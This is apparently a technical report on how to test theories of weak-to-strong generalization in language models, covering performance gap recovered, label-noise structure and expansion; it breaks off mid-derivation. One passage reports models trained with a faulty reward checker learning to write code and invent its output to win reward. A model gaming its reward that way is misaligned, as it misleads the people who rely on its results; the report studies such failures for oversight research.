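# Testing the assumptions of weak-to-strong generalization theory in language model experiments

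## Setting up the experiment and stating what is to be tested

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a model learns a task from a weaker model's flawed answers and becomes better at it than the weaker model. The usual experiment uses two pretrained language models of different sizes. The small one learns the task from correct answers and then labels new examples, getting some of them wrong. The large one learns only from those labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran this experiment with models from the GPT-4 family in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Their tasks were 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The large model outperformed the small one in almost every setting.

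They were interested in supervising future AI systems. Developers steer today's assistants largely through human judgements of their output, but people may be unable to judge the output of a system much more capable than they are. The experiment uses the small model in place of the human supervisor.

Several theoretical papers have since proved that a gain of this kind must occur under certain conditions on the data, the large model or the training. Only measurement can establish whether real language models meet these conditions, and most of the measurements start from the same experiment.

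### The standard procedure

The experimenter takes a dataset with known correct answers, called the true labels, and splits it in half. Burns and colleagues kept related examples, such as several questions about one passage, in the same half.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half, with true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Run the weak supervisor on the second half and record its predictions. These are the weak labels.
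3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the second half with the weak labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. This is the strong ceiling.
5. Score all three models against true labels on a test set that none of them trained on.

The weak labels have to come from held-out examples because a model usually does better on its own training data than on new data. Labels from the half the supervisor trained on would therefore contain too few of the mistakes the experiment studies. Weak labels can be hard (a class) or soft (a probability for each class). Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language datasets and, for chess, the single move that the supervisor rated most likely. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) specifies that the ceiling model trains on the same examples as the student, so that the two runs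 differ only in their labels. The procedure has changed little since 2023. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the same steps and describes them as the pipeline that later work adopted.

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. Its description specifies a further split of the data, a validation set with only weak labels, which the experimenter uses to decide when to stop training. Stopping when accuracy on true labels peaks would be cheating, since nobody has true labels in the situation that the experiment imitates. Burns and colleagues found that stopping this way on the language datasets raised the share of the performance gap that the student recovered (defined below) by 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 points over stopping based on weak labels.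 Anyone judging a published gain should therefore find out how the experimenters chose the stopping point and the learning rate. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they scored students against true labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept their largest model and about half of the language datasets out of that process.

The experiment also needs a weak supervisor that beats random guessing on the tasks and a strong student that is substantially more capable. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) chose Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and Qwen3-4B-Base for these reasons. If the two models perform equally well, there is no performance gap to recover, and if the supervisor is at chance level, its labels give the student no usable signal about what the task is.

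### Why a student might only copy

At first sight, the experiment should fail, because training pushes the student to match the weak labels, and the best possible match is an exact copy of the supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited training data, naive fitting should produce such a copy, which would score the same as the supervisor. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) starts from the same expectation that a powerful enough classifier should simply fit its teacher.

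In their example of this, the supervisor is a crude rule that labels any text containing "incredible" positive and any text containing "horrible" negative. A student that only weighs which words occur can fit these labels perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words. It then repeats every error the rule makes and has no basis for classifying text that contains neither word. A linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns sentences into vectors, improves on the rule when trained on the same labels. Since both students are trained on the same labels, the improvement must come from the second student itself.

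Burns and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a strong pretrained model already represents many tasks well, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to perform. EleutherAI offers a Bayesian interpretation in which the training data fit the supervisor's labelling patterns better than the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth, which can outweigh the evidence when data are limited.

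Real students copy some of their supervisors' mistakes and correct others. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their supervisors on noticeably more test examples than the supervisors got right. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, so any agreement beyond that must come from shared mistakes. Larger students shared fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they have more capacity to learn them. A theory of weak-to-strong generalization has to explain why students copy only some of the mistakes.

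### Gain and performance gap recovered

The gain is the student's performance minus the weak supervisor's, both against true labels. It can be a gain in accuracy or a reduction in loss, and the two can come apart, so it is worth stating which one is meant. Burns and colleagues also introduced a relative measure, performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

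If a supervisor has 70% accuracy, its student has 78% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has gained 8 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 40%. PGR is 0% when the student only matches its supervisor and 100% when it reaches the ceiling, which is the accuracy it would have if trained on true labels.

If the three accuracies are instead 70%, 71% and 72%, PGR is 50%. This is higher than in the first case but less reliable, because the student gained only one percentage point. A one-point change in the student's accuracy would move PGR to 0 or 100%, whereas in the first case it would move PGR by only 5 percentage points. With a test set of 1,000 examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about 1.4 points, which is larger than the student's whole gain.

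Published results contain both situations. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), a student's accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 became a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. The reported figures imply a gap of about 21 points between supervisor and ceiling, and dividing by that gap magnified the error nearly five times. With a gap of 2 points, the same error would have been ±0.45. The denominator can even be negative. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports a run on HellaSwag, a dataset of sentence completions, in which the supervisor (Mistral-7B, 0.894) beat the ceiling (Llama3-8B, 0.891). The paper rightly treats PGR as invalid there. A student that scored 0.888, worse than both, would have had a PGR of 200%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the same two models scored 0.116 and 0.126, so PGR is defined, but its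 denominator is only one point of accuracy.

EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 on them. Its scores are areas under the ROC curve (the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one), so a PGR computed from them is not comparable with one computed from accuracies.

PGR can also hide changes in gain and accuracy when the supervisor changes. If the supervisor in the worked example is 80% accurate instead of 70%, and the student reaches 84%, PGR is still 40%, but the gain is half as large and the student is 6 points more accurate. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) met a similar problem in practice. It found that differences in PGR across supervisors gave no meaningful insight, and it reported test accuracy instead.

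The term "ceiling" is also slightly misleading, because a student can score above it. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which trains models to predict human preferences between replies, students under one training method scored on average 0.11 points higher than the model trained on true labels. The strong ceiling is itself a fine-tuning run, with its own noise and hyperparameters, and it has to change along with the student. When Burns and colleagues gave their student an extra stage of training on unlabelled dialogue, they did the same for the ceiling. Otherwise they would have credited weak supervision with an improvement that any version of the model would have shown.

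For testing theories, the plain gain is usually the better quantity, because most of the theorems compare the student with its supervisor and never mention the ceiling. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) states that its own analysis uses the ceiling only as a reference in PGR. That paper computes PGR from excess risk (expected loss above the lowest attainable) and adds a second ratio, which compares the student with the same large model fine-tuned on the few true labels available. If the student does worse than that model, the experimenter would have done better to skip the supervisor. The second ratio is useful for judging the method's practical value, but a theory can be right about the gain even when the method is not worth using.

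### Four assumptions and what would count against them

A typical theorem in this field has the form "if these conditions hold, the gain is at least a certain size". Experiments cannot refute such a theorem, but they can show that language models don't meet its conditions, or that the gain appears or disappears regardless of whether the conditions hold. In either case, the theorem may be correct and still not explain the gains that people observe. This report uses "counts against" in that sense.

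Lang and colleagues assume that the data has expansion, meaning that examples with wrong weak labels have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases. If the student tends to give neighbours the same answer, it cannot copy a mistake without also getting many correctly labelled examples wrong, which its training penalizes. The theory predicts that students correct more of their supervisor's errors where there is more expansion. It would count against the theory if students copied errors despite plenty of expansion and consistent answers on neighbours, or if they corrected errors just as often where wrongly labelled examples had hardly any correctly labelled neighbours.

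Another line of theory relates the gain to misfit, the distance between the trained student's predictions and the weak supervisor's. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that, for numerical predictions under squared error, the gain is at least as large as the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error can be at most 0.20. The proof relies mainly on two conditions, realizability (some function the student can learn equals the true labelling) and convexity (any weighted average of two functions the student can learn is also one it can learn). Gains clearly smaller than the misfit, or unrelated to it across students, would count against the relation. Charikar and colleagues do not claim the result for classification, so an experiment that measures accuracy tests an extension of their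 theorem. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar relation, again under assumptions, for divergences between output distributions.

The idea that the student already represents the concept needed for the task can be tested as linear availability, which means that a linear classifier can predict the true concept from the student's internal representation. If linear availability produces the gain, fine-tuning on weak labels mostly selects a concept that is already there, and gains should be larger on tasks where such a classifier, trained on true labels, does well. It would count against this explanation if the classifier did well but the student showed no gain, or if gains were just as large on tasks where the classifier is no more accurate than the weak supervisor.

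The remaining assumption concerns how closely the student should fit the weak labels, and two theories make opposite predictions about it. The first is that a close fit is harmful because the student learns the supervisor's errors, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* therefore advises against excessive training of the student. If this is right, accuracy on true labels should peak and then fall while the fit to the weak labels keeps improving. Accuracy that kept rising would be evidence against this theory. The second is that overfitting can be benign, meaning that the student fits every weak label, errors included, and still predicts well on new data. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) proves this for a simplified linear model, in which the student's accuracy moves from random guessing to perfect as the number of weakly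 labelled examples grows. If overfitting is benign, accuracy should hold steady or rise even after the student reproduces all its training labels, and a clear fall at that point would be evidence against the theory.

This is probably compatible with the argument that a student given unlimited data must end up copying its supervisor, because the two seem to describe different limits. That argument holds the student fixed while the data grow. In the linear model, the student always has more features than examples, so it can always absorb errors harmlessly. Experiments are needed to find out which limit a language model resembles under ordinary fine-tuning.

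### Three kinds of test

Papers in this area often say that experiments "validate" a theory, which can mean any of three things. In an assumption check, the experimenter tests the assumption directly, for example by counting the correctly labelled neighbours of wrongly labelled examples. In a gain check, the experimenter tests whether the student improves as predicted. In a break test, the experimenter deliberately removes the assumption to see whether the gain disappears.

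Checking whether an assumption holds doesn't show whether the assumed property is related to the gain, but a failed check can count against a theory even before anyone measures a gain. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the student's final-layer activations with true labels and got 72% accuracy on average, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model. So linear availability holds only partly for those tasks, at least at that layer, which is a problem for a theory that needs it to hold exactly.

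Gain checks are the most common tests and, on their own, the weakest, because a gain appears in nearly every setting. EleutherAI found one on all 21 datasets where its models had not reached near-perfect scores. If a positive gain has a 95% probability under each of expansion, misfit and linear availability, observing one does not change the relative odds of the three. A positive gain is evidence against the view that students only copy, but Burns and colleagues had already ruled out the pure form of that view.

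Checking the gain is a stronger test when the theory predicts the gain's size or how gains are ordered. Charikar and colleagues tested whether the gain roughly equals the misfit, a much riskier prediction than a gain above zero. They plotted the two for 100 artificial tasks and found them nearly equal. A correlation across models can still mislead, because larger students differ from smaller ones in many ways. They tend to represent tasks better, they disagree with their supervisors more, and on many tasks they gain more. Almost any quantity that grows with model size will then correlate with the gain, whether or not it helps produce it.

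Break tests get around this by changing one condition while trying to hold the others fixed. Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles of their networks, so that the network with the better representation supplied the labels and the one with the poorer representation learned from them. The learner could no longer represent the true function well, so realizability failed, and the misfit now matched the loss in accuracy instead of the gain. This result is much more informative than another plot with the usual roles, because it shows that misfit alone does not determine whether accuracy rises or falls. Someone who measured misfit without checking realizability could predict an improvement when accuracy would actually fall.

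If the gain survives a break test, the assumption was not necessary in that setting, though it may still be sufficient elsewhere. If the gain vanishes, the experimenter has to check that the test changed nothing else that could explain the loss. A change that also lowers the supervisor's accuracy or the ceiling can shrink the gain even if the assumption is irrelevant, so both have to be measured again afterwards, along with the assumed quantity itself. Burns and colleagues held the supervisor's accuracy constant in a small experiment on science questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce its errors exactly, and the student hardly improved on it. In the other, they flipped true labels at random until the weak labels were exactly as accurate as before. With only the pattern of errors changed, the student did far better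 than its labels.

A break test can have a large effect without showing which assumption mattered. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt giving the supervisor's verdict on the example, which made the supervisor trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The true concept was presumably as readable inside the student as before, so the result suggests that linear availability is not enough by itself and that the outcome depends on how easy the truth is to learn compared with the supervisor's errors. But expansion could also explain the result. A student that follows the added sentence will change its answer whenever the verdict changes, even between two paraphrases of one question, and the theory of Lang and colleagues gives no guarantee for such a student. Deciding between the two explanations would have required measuring both the relative ease of learning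 the truth and the student's consistency across paraphrases, before and after adding the sentence.

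## Choosing the source of label errors: real weak models or simulated noise

In the standard procedure, a small model produces the wrong labels. Experimenters can instead flip some of the true labels at random, which saves a training run and lets them set the error rate exactly. The two sets of labels can be equally accurate and still have very different effects on a student, because a model's mistakes, unlike random flips, usually have a pattern.

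### Why equal accuracy is not enough

A trained classifier gives the same label every time it processes the same review, so the probability of a wrong label for any given review is either 0 or 1. Lang and colleagues point out that this rules out several standard models of label noise, including class-conditional noise, in which every positive review has the same chance of getting a wrong label, whatever its text contains. A guarantee proved for class-conditional noise therefore doesn't cover a student that learns from a real weak model. They also doubt that instance-dependent noise, where the chance varies with the input, is a suitable description when that chance is always 0 or 1.

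Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 30% of them wrong. If the errors are random, about 70% of the labels are correct in any large group of similar reviews. The student can't predict which labels are wrong, so even if it is trained only to match the weak labels, it does best by predicting the true class every time. With enough data, its accuracy approaches 100%, although its predictions match only 70% of its training labels.

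Now suppose that 30% of the reviews contain a negation and that the supervisor gets exactly those wrong, perhaps because it treats "not good" as praise. A student can fit every label by learning the true sentiment plus one extra rule, "negation reverses the label". It then repeats all of the supervisor's mistakes and is 70% accurate. Predicting the true sentiment alone would fit only 70% of the labels, so training pushes the student to learn the extra rule as well.

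These cases differ in whether the student can predict from the text which labels are wrong. Determinism is not quite the difference, because randomly flipped labels are also fixed once the experimenter saves the file. Within a group of reviews where the student can't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones, it fits the weak labels best by copying the errors if most of the labels are wrong and correcting them otherwise. The table applies this to four supervisors that are all 70% accurate, and to a student that has unlimited data and can detect negations but has no other information about the errors.

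| Where the supervisor errs | Student's accuracy | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| On a random 30% of all reviews | 100% | +30 points |
| On every review with a negation (30% of reviews) | 70% | 0 |
| On 60% of reviews with a negation (50% of reviews) | 50% | −20 points |
| On 40% of reviews with a negation (75% of reviews) | 100% | +30 points |

In the third row the student does worse than its supervisor, because it extends a frequent mistake to every review with a negation. The calculation ignores pretraining, which may favour the true rule when data are limited.

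*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes a similar point for students that fit numerical labels by linear projection. The weak labels are $y + e$, where $y$ is the true labelling and $e$ is the supervisor's error. If the student can represent $y$ exactly, its predictions are $y + Pe$, where $P$ projects onto the functions that the student can express. The student's error is therefore $Pe$, the transmitted part of the supervisor's error. When the supervisor's errors are independent with mean zero and equal variance, a student with $d$ features and $n$ examples keeps on average a fraction $d/n$ of their squared size, which is a tenth for 1,000 features and 10,000 examples. An error that is itself a linear function of the student's features is transmitted in full. The size of a supervisor's error is therefore a poor guide to how useful the supervisor is, and the best supervisor for one student may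 not be the best for another.

### Simulated supervisors in the original experiments

Burns and colleagues tested the effect of error patterns in several ways. In the small experiment on science questions described earlier, supervisors and students were linear classifiers on the internal features of a mid-sized GPT-4-family model, and each supervisor used only the first *k* features. The supervisors learned from 10,000 examples and then gave hard labels to another 13,000. The students could have reproduced these supervisors exactly but did not, which Burns and colleagues attributed to finite data and light regularization.

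In a further version of the experiment, the researchers mixed these systematic errors with random ones by flipping some of the 300-feature classifier's labels at random. Students with access to all the features were about as accurate as the 300-feature classifier had been before the flips. They had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Real weak labels are probably similar mixtures, since some of a small model's mistakes follow a rule that the student can learn and others depend on quirks that it can't. A student may therefore outperform its supervisor just by averaging out the unpredictable mistakes, while still copying every predictable one.

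On the language datasets, Burns and colleagues compared six sets of labels with identical error rates. One came from the weak supervisor. For the others they started from true labels and flipped:

- random examples
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the examples on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct

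PGR varied widely between these sets. With the weak supervisor's labels, students often improved early in training and then began to imitate its errors. They imitated errors much faster when the flipped labels were those on the longest prompts, which is an easy rule to learn. With random flips, they often kept improving throughout training.

Some of the difference between the weak supervisor and the other five label sets could come from the format of the labels. The weak supervisor's labels were made as in the main experiments, which used soft labels for language datasets, whereas labels flipped from the truth are presumably hard. The differences among the five flipped sets don't have this problem, and they are enough to show that the pattern of errors matters.

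Easy-to-copy errors also limited a method that Burns and colleagues designed to prevent copying. They added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. This raised average PGR to around 0.8 on the ordinary tasks, but when every prompt contained the supervisor's verdict, PGR with the same loss was 0.046 ± 0.108. Testing such a method only on random flips would not reveal this problem.

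### Other comparisons of random and systematic errors

Most studies outside weak-to-strong generalization find that systematic errors do more damage, but some compare types of error across different datasets. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) found that the language model BERT lost only about 10% in test accuracy when 70% of the labels were wrong through injected noise, but up to 35% when rules had produced the labels and half were wrong. The injected noise was in English news and film reviews, while the rule-based labels were in Hausa and Yorùbá, so the languages and datasets could explain part of the gap. *NoiseBench* (2024) avoids this problem by providing seven versions of one dataset for finding names in text, with the same sentences but label errors from different sources, such as experts, crowd workers and large language models. Models memorized these real errors immediately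 and took longer to memorize simulated ones.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) offers a comparison closer to weak supervision, in which small transformers learned addition partly from their own answers. After eight rounds, the researchers trained them on 19-digit sums with varying shares of random labels. The models stayed robust with up to 80% of labels corrupted, but their own biased answers harmed them more than random labels of similar accuracy. The supervisor is an earlier version of the student, so its errors are likely to be unusually easy for the student to reproduce.

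The 80% figure doesn't apply to tasks with two classes. If wrong answers are scattered over thousands of numbers, the correct sum can still be the most common label when 80% of labels are wrong. With two classes, an error rate above 50% makes the wrong answer the majority. Reports of how much noise a model tolerates are therefore hard to interpret without the number of possible answers.

Pretraining complicates all these comparisons, since a pretrained model may already favour true answers. Krestnikov (2026) avoided this by training transformers from scratch in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Every mathematical problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only reproduced the training frequencies would put 50% of the probability on the correct solution. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters put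 59.0% on the correct solution. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, it put 48.8% there, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the length of the answers. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth with either kind of error.

Krestnikov then varied only how the corpus selected its wrong answers. In models of up to about 3 billion parameters, a learnable selection rule lowered the correct share from 55% to 43%. But one false rule, constructed differently, received less probability than the truth, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it. Models don't always adopt consistent errors, which is a good reason to measure how learnable errors are instead of inferring it from how they were made.

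In the same experiments, comparing the correct solution with only the one wrong solution in the corpus made the model look right 87.4% of the time, because random errors had spread the rest of its probability over many other wrong answers. An experimenter who compares random and systematic errors on tasks with many possible answers has to add up the probabilities of all the wrong answers.

Reinforcement learning offers further evidence that error rates are poor predictors of performance. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on decimal sums, using a program that rewarded correct answers, and added errors to that program. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final performance. When the program also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance levelled off early. When the accepted word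 was "python", performance fell almost to zero, because the models learned to write code and invent its output. Errors on one side of the correct answer also caused a collapse, while errors on both sides caused only a plateau, even though the error rate was higher.

These models could steer towards the errors by changing what they wrote. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor sets the labels beforehand, so similar collapses may not occur. Egashira and colleagues also found that systematically rejecting some correct answers only delayed learning, much as random noise did. A systematic error does lasting harm only if the model can gain by adopting it.

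Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier claims that such training tolerates wrong answers. They found correct answers mixed into data that other researchers had described as entirely wrong. After they re-checked the data, truly incorrect annotations lowered performance on mathematics by 8–10%. Real human errors lowered performance by 5–12% on translating questions into database queries. According to Egashira and colleagues, Zhu and Kang also found that replacing the true answers with random ones made performance collapse completely, while another language model's wrong answers only reduced the improvement. Random errors are usually milder than a model's errors, but only as long as correct labels remain the most common. The ranking probably reversed here because no correct labels were left for averaging to recover,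 and because a model's wrong answer is often closer to the truth than a random one.

### Errors from spurious correlations

A supervisor often errs because it relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer. If most waterbirds in its training photographs appear over water, it may misclassify those on land. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied students trained on such labels. Their results depend on the share of minority examples, such as waterbirds on land, in the labelled data that trains the supervisor ($\eta_\ell$) and in the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student ($\eta_u$).

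They analyse linear regression on fixed features, where both models could represent the true function and the student simply needs less data to learn it. The result is easiest to follow when the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and weakly labelled data are plentiful. The gain, as a reduction in squared error, is then proportional to

$$(p_T - 1) + m\left[(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 - (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2\right]$$

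Here $\eta_t$ is the minority share in the test data, $m$ measures how far apart the groups are in the supervisor's representation, and $p_T$, which is at least 2, grows with the number of group features the supervisor uses. The first term, which reflects the student's more compact representation, is always positive, but the bracket can be negative.

Suppose the test set is balanced ($\eta_t = 0.5$) and the supervisor was trained with a minority share of 0.4. If the unlabelled data also have a share of 0.4, the bracket is 0.01 and the student improves. If their share is 0.1, the bracket is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, and the student does worse than its supervisor whenever $m$ exceeds $12.5(p_T-1)$. Adding weakly labelled data can't help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited amount.

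Balancing the student's data can therefore reduce the gain. Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with pretrained vision models, training only the final classification layer. When the supervisor had learned from imbalanced data, accuracy gains were positive when the unlabelled data were equally imbalanced and shrank as the unlabelled data became more balanced. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, adding minority examples to the unlabelled set increased the gain.

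This test did not use language models, but it exposes a weakness of the standard procedure. Splitting one dataset in half at random gives both halves nearly the same composition, so the usual experiment only covers conditions where this theory predicts a gain. But a human supervisor's examples may well differ from the ones a student has to learn from. To test the prediction with text, an experimenter could vary the share of reviews with negations separately in each half, then compare gains at equal supervisor accuracy.

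Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which group an example belongs to. After the usual training, the student trains again on the weak labels for the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement less than cross-entropy does. If the student assigns probability $p$ to the weak label, this loss is $(1-p^q)/q$. It approaches cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 0, but for larger $q$ it never exceeds $1/q$, so a single wrong label can't dominate the loss.

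Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative improvements between 4.3% and 11.7% depending on the dataset. On the waterbirds dataset, with an imbalanced supervisor and balanced unlabelled data, selecting confident examples contributed more than replacing cross-entropy. Retraining on all examples instead of only the confident ones lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, while going back to cross-entropy lowered it by 1.0. In that setting the confident subset tended to contain fewer minority examples, so retraining works partly by making the student's data resemble the supervisor's again. Correcting wrong labels may therefore account for less of the accuracy gain than it appears to.

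### Making the comparison fair

To attribute a difference in gain to the pattern of errors, an experimenter has to hold other properties of the labels fixed, starting with their format. A weak model's soft label of 0.55 indicates low confidence, which the student can't learn from a flipped label. The simplest solution is to convert both sets to hard labels. If soft labels are essential, the experimenter can give each flipped label a confidence drawn from those the supervisor assigned to its own mistakes, and each correct label one drawn from those it assigned to its correct answers. This keeps the overall distribution of confidence but breaks its link with particular inputs.

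Simulated noise should also match the real supervisor's error rate within each class. The keyword supervisor that Lang and colleagues used on film reviews mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered and 33% of the positive ones. The student reduced the error on negative reviews to 4%, but its error on positive reviews was 35%, slightly higher than the supervisor's (both student figures are the worst of five training runs). Random flips at 33% would still leave a clear majority of correct labels, so the error rate alone can't explain the failure on positive reviews. With more than two classes, the experimenter has to match the whole confusion matrix, which records how often each true class receives each label. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) shows these matrices side by side for labels from language models,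 hand-written rules and three kinds of synthetic noise.

Simulated errors also need to match the weak model's errors in difficulty, because a weak model makes most of its mistakes on hard examples, while random flips fall on easy ones too. Burns and colleagues define an example's difficulty by the smallest model that consistently gets it right after training on true labels. An experimenter can group examples by class and difficulty, count the supervisor's errors in each group, and flip the same number of true labels at random within that group. If the student gains as much from these labels as from the real weak labels, class and difficulty account for the effect of the errors. If it gains more from the simulated labels, the real errors contain some finer pattern that the student has learned.

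The groups must not be too small, because with a single example in each, the matched labels are identical to the supervisor's. Groups in which the supervisor is wrong more than half the time need separate reporting, because random flips at that rate teach the student to predict the opposite of the correct label there.

### Measuring how learnable the errors are

A more direct test is to train a model to predict the supervisor's errors. The experimenter fine-tunes a fresh copy of the student's pretrained model to predict whether the supervisor labeled each input correctly. This model should train on as many examples as the student will, and the experimenter should score it on held-out examples. The area under the ROC curve is a better metric than accuracy, because if the supervisor is wrong on 30% of examples, a model that always predicts "right" is 70% accurate. The area should be close to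 0.5 when the errors are random flips, so running that case as a control can reveal mistakes in the setup.

The predicted probabilities are even more useful. If $\hat e(x)$ is the estimated probability that the supervisor is wrong on input $x$, then by the majority argument the student should copy the errors where $\hat e(x)$ exceeds 0.5 and correct them elsewhere. Its accuracy should be roughly the share of inputs with $\hat e(x)$ below 0.5. For the third supervisor in the table, this gives the correct figure of 50%. An area under the curve well above 0.5 doesn't by itself predict copying, because errors can be more likely on some inputs than on others without being the majority on any of them.

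If the student copies fewer errors than $\hat e(x)$ implies, something other than averaging is helping it, such as a pretrained preference for the true concept. If it copies more, it may be memorizing individual labels. The method needs true labels and well-calibrated probabilities, and its result applies only to the model size and amount of data tested. Burns and colleagues stress that the structure of errors has to be judged relative to a particular strong model.

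A second measurement compares the supervisor's errors with mistakes that the student would have made anyway. *SIMIT* (2026), a self-improvement method for models that process images and text, uses such a comparison to assess training labels. According to the paper, two label sources with the same error rate can have different effects, because wrong labels that match a model's existing mistakes reinforce them. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the experimenter can prompt the student before fine-tuning and record the supervisor's error rate separately on the questions the student gets right and on those it gets wrong. If most of the supervisor's errors fall on questions the student also gets wrong, the student has little knowledge of its own with which to correct them.

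### Which conclusions carry over to real supervisors

Random flips remain useful as a control. They show what averaging alone can achieve at a given label accuracy and amount of data. If a student trained on a two-class task with 30% of labels randomly flipped can't become more accurate than those labels, it probably has too few examples or a poor training setup. Random flips also give a rough upper limit for the gain, because real weak labels of the same accuracy will usually produce less. A supervisor whose errors all fall on ambiguous examples could be an exception.

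Experiments that use only random label flips do not show how much noise a student tolerates from a real weak supervisor, or whether a method prevents the student from copying that supervisor's errors. A theorem that assumes independent errors may still describe the unpredictable part of a real supervisor's mistakes. Applying it would require estimating the size of that part, for instance with the error predictor above, and using that estimate instead of the supervisor's total error rate.

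Even a real weak model only approximates a human labeller. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models human labelling errors as resulting from the item, the annotator and the circumstances of annotation together. A majority vote among several people can remove errors caused by inattention or individual habits, but not mistakes that nearly everyone makes on the same item. These shared mistakes are the ones a student can most easily learn as a rule. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, so such models might copy human mistakes more readily than today's students copy the mistakes of small models.

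Label errors can also come from human annotators. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) takes some of its wrong training labels from annotators who disagreed with the others, and compares them with random flips at the same 15% noise level. The same design would work for a weak-to-strong experiment on any dataset that keeps each annotator's judgements.

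## Measuring expansion in text data

According to the expansion argument outlined earlier, a student that answers consistently on paraphrases can't copy its supervisor's errors without also getting many examples wrong that the supervisor labeled correctly. Lang and colleagues turned this argument into a bound on the student's error that doesn't require the label errors to be random. They also tried to test whether expansion holds for real text, which most earlier work on similar assumptions had not attempted.

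Their theory covers two effects. Pseudolabel correction means the student is right on inputs that the supervisor labelled wrongly. Coverage expansion means the student does well on inputs that the supervisor didn't label, for instance because the supervisor is a rule that applies only to some texts, or because the experimenter kept only its confident labels. In the standard procedure the supervisor labels every input, so only pseudolabel correction applies.

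### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

A neighbourhood function $\mathcal{N}$ assigns to each input $x$ a set of inputs that count as close to it. The only formal requirement is symmetry, meaning that if $x'$ is a neighbour of $x$, then $x$ is a neighbour of $x'$. The neighbours of a text could be its fluent paraphrases, or all texts whose internal representations lie within some distance of its own.

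Robustness describes how consistently a student $f$ labels neighbouring inputs. Let $r(f,x)$ be the probability that $f$ gives a random neighbour of $x$ a different label from $x$. The student is η-robust at $x$ if $r(f,x) \le \eta$. Adversarial robustness is the strict case $\eta = 0$, where no neighbour may change the answer. Average-case robustness only requires that $r(f,x)$, averaged over all inputs, is at most a small number $\gamma$. By Markov's inequality, such a student fails to be η-robust on at most a fraction $\gamma/\eta$ of inputs. For example, if a random paraphrase changes the answer 2% of the time, the student is 0.2-robust on at least 90% of inputs.

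Expansion relates two sets of inputs, $A$ and $B$. The data satisfy $(c,q)$-expansion on $(A,B)$ if

$$P(\mathcal{N}(U)\mid A) > c\,P(U\mid B) \quad\text{for every } U \subset B \text{ with } P(U\mid B) > q$$

For pseudolabel correction, $B$ contains the correctly labelled inputs of one true class, and $A$ contains the wrongly labelled inputs of the same class. If $c = 0.8$, then for any half of the correctly labelled positive reviews, more than 40% of the wrongly labelled positive reviews must have a neighbour in that half. Small sets are exempt from this condition, and $q$ sets the size cutoff.

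Few datasets would satisfy this condition for every subset, since $U$ could be the set of reviews that have no wrongly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues therefore require expansion only for sets that the student class can produce. For each student $f$ in the class, this set contains the correctly labelled inputs on which $f$ is robust and correct. The value of $c$ therefore depends on the supervisor, the neighbourhood and the student class as well as the data.

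### From expansion to a bound on the error

Take one true class, on which the supervisor has an error rate $\alpha$ below one half. Let $u$ be the share of its wrong labels that the student corrects. In a task with two classes, the student's true error on this class is

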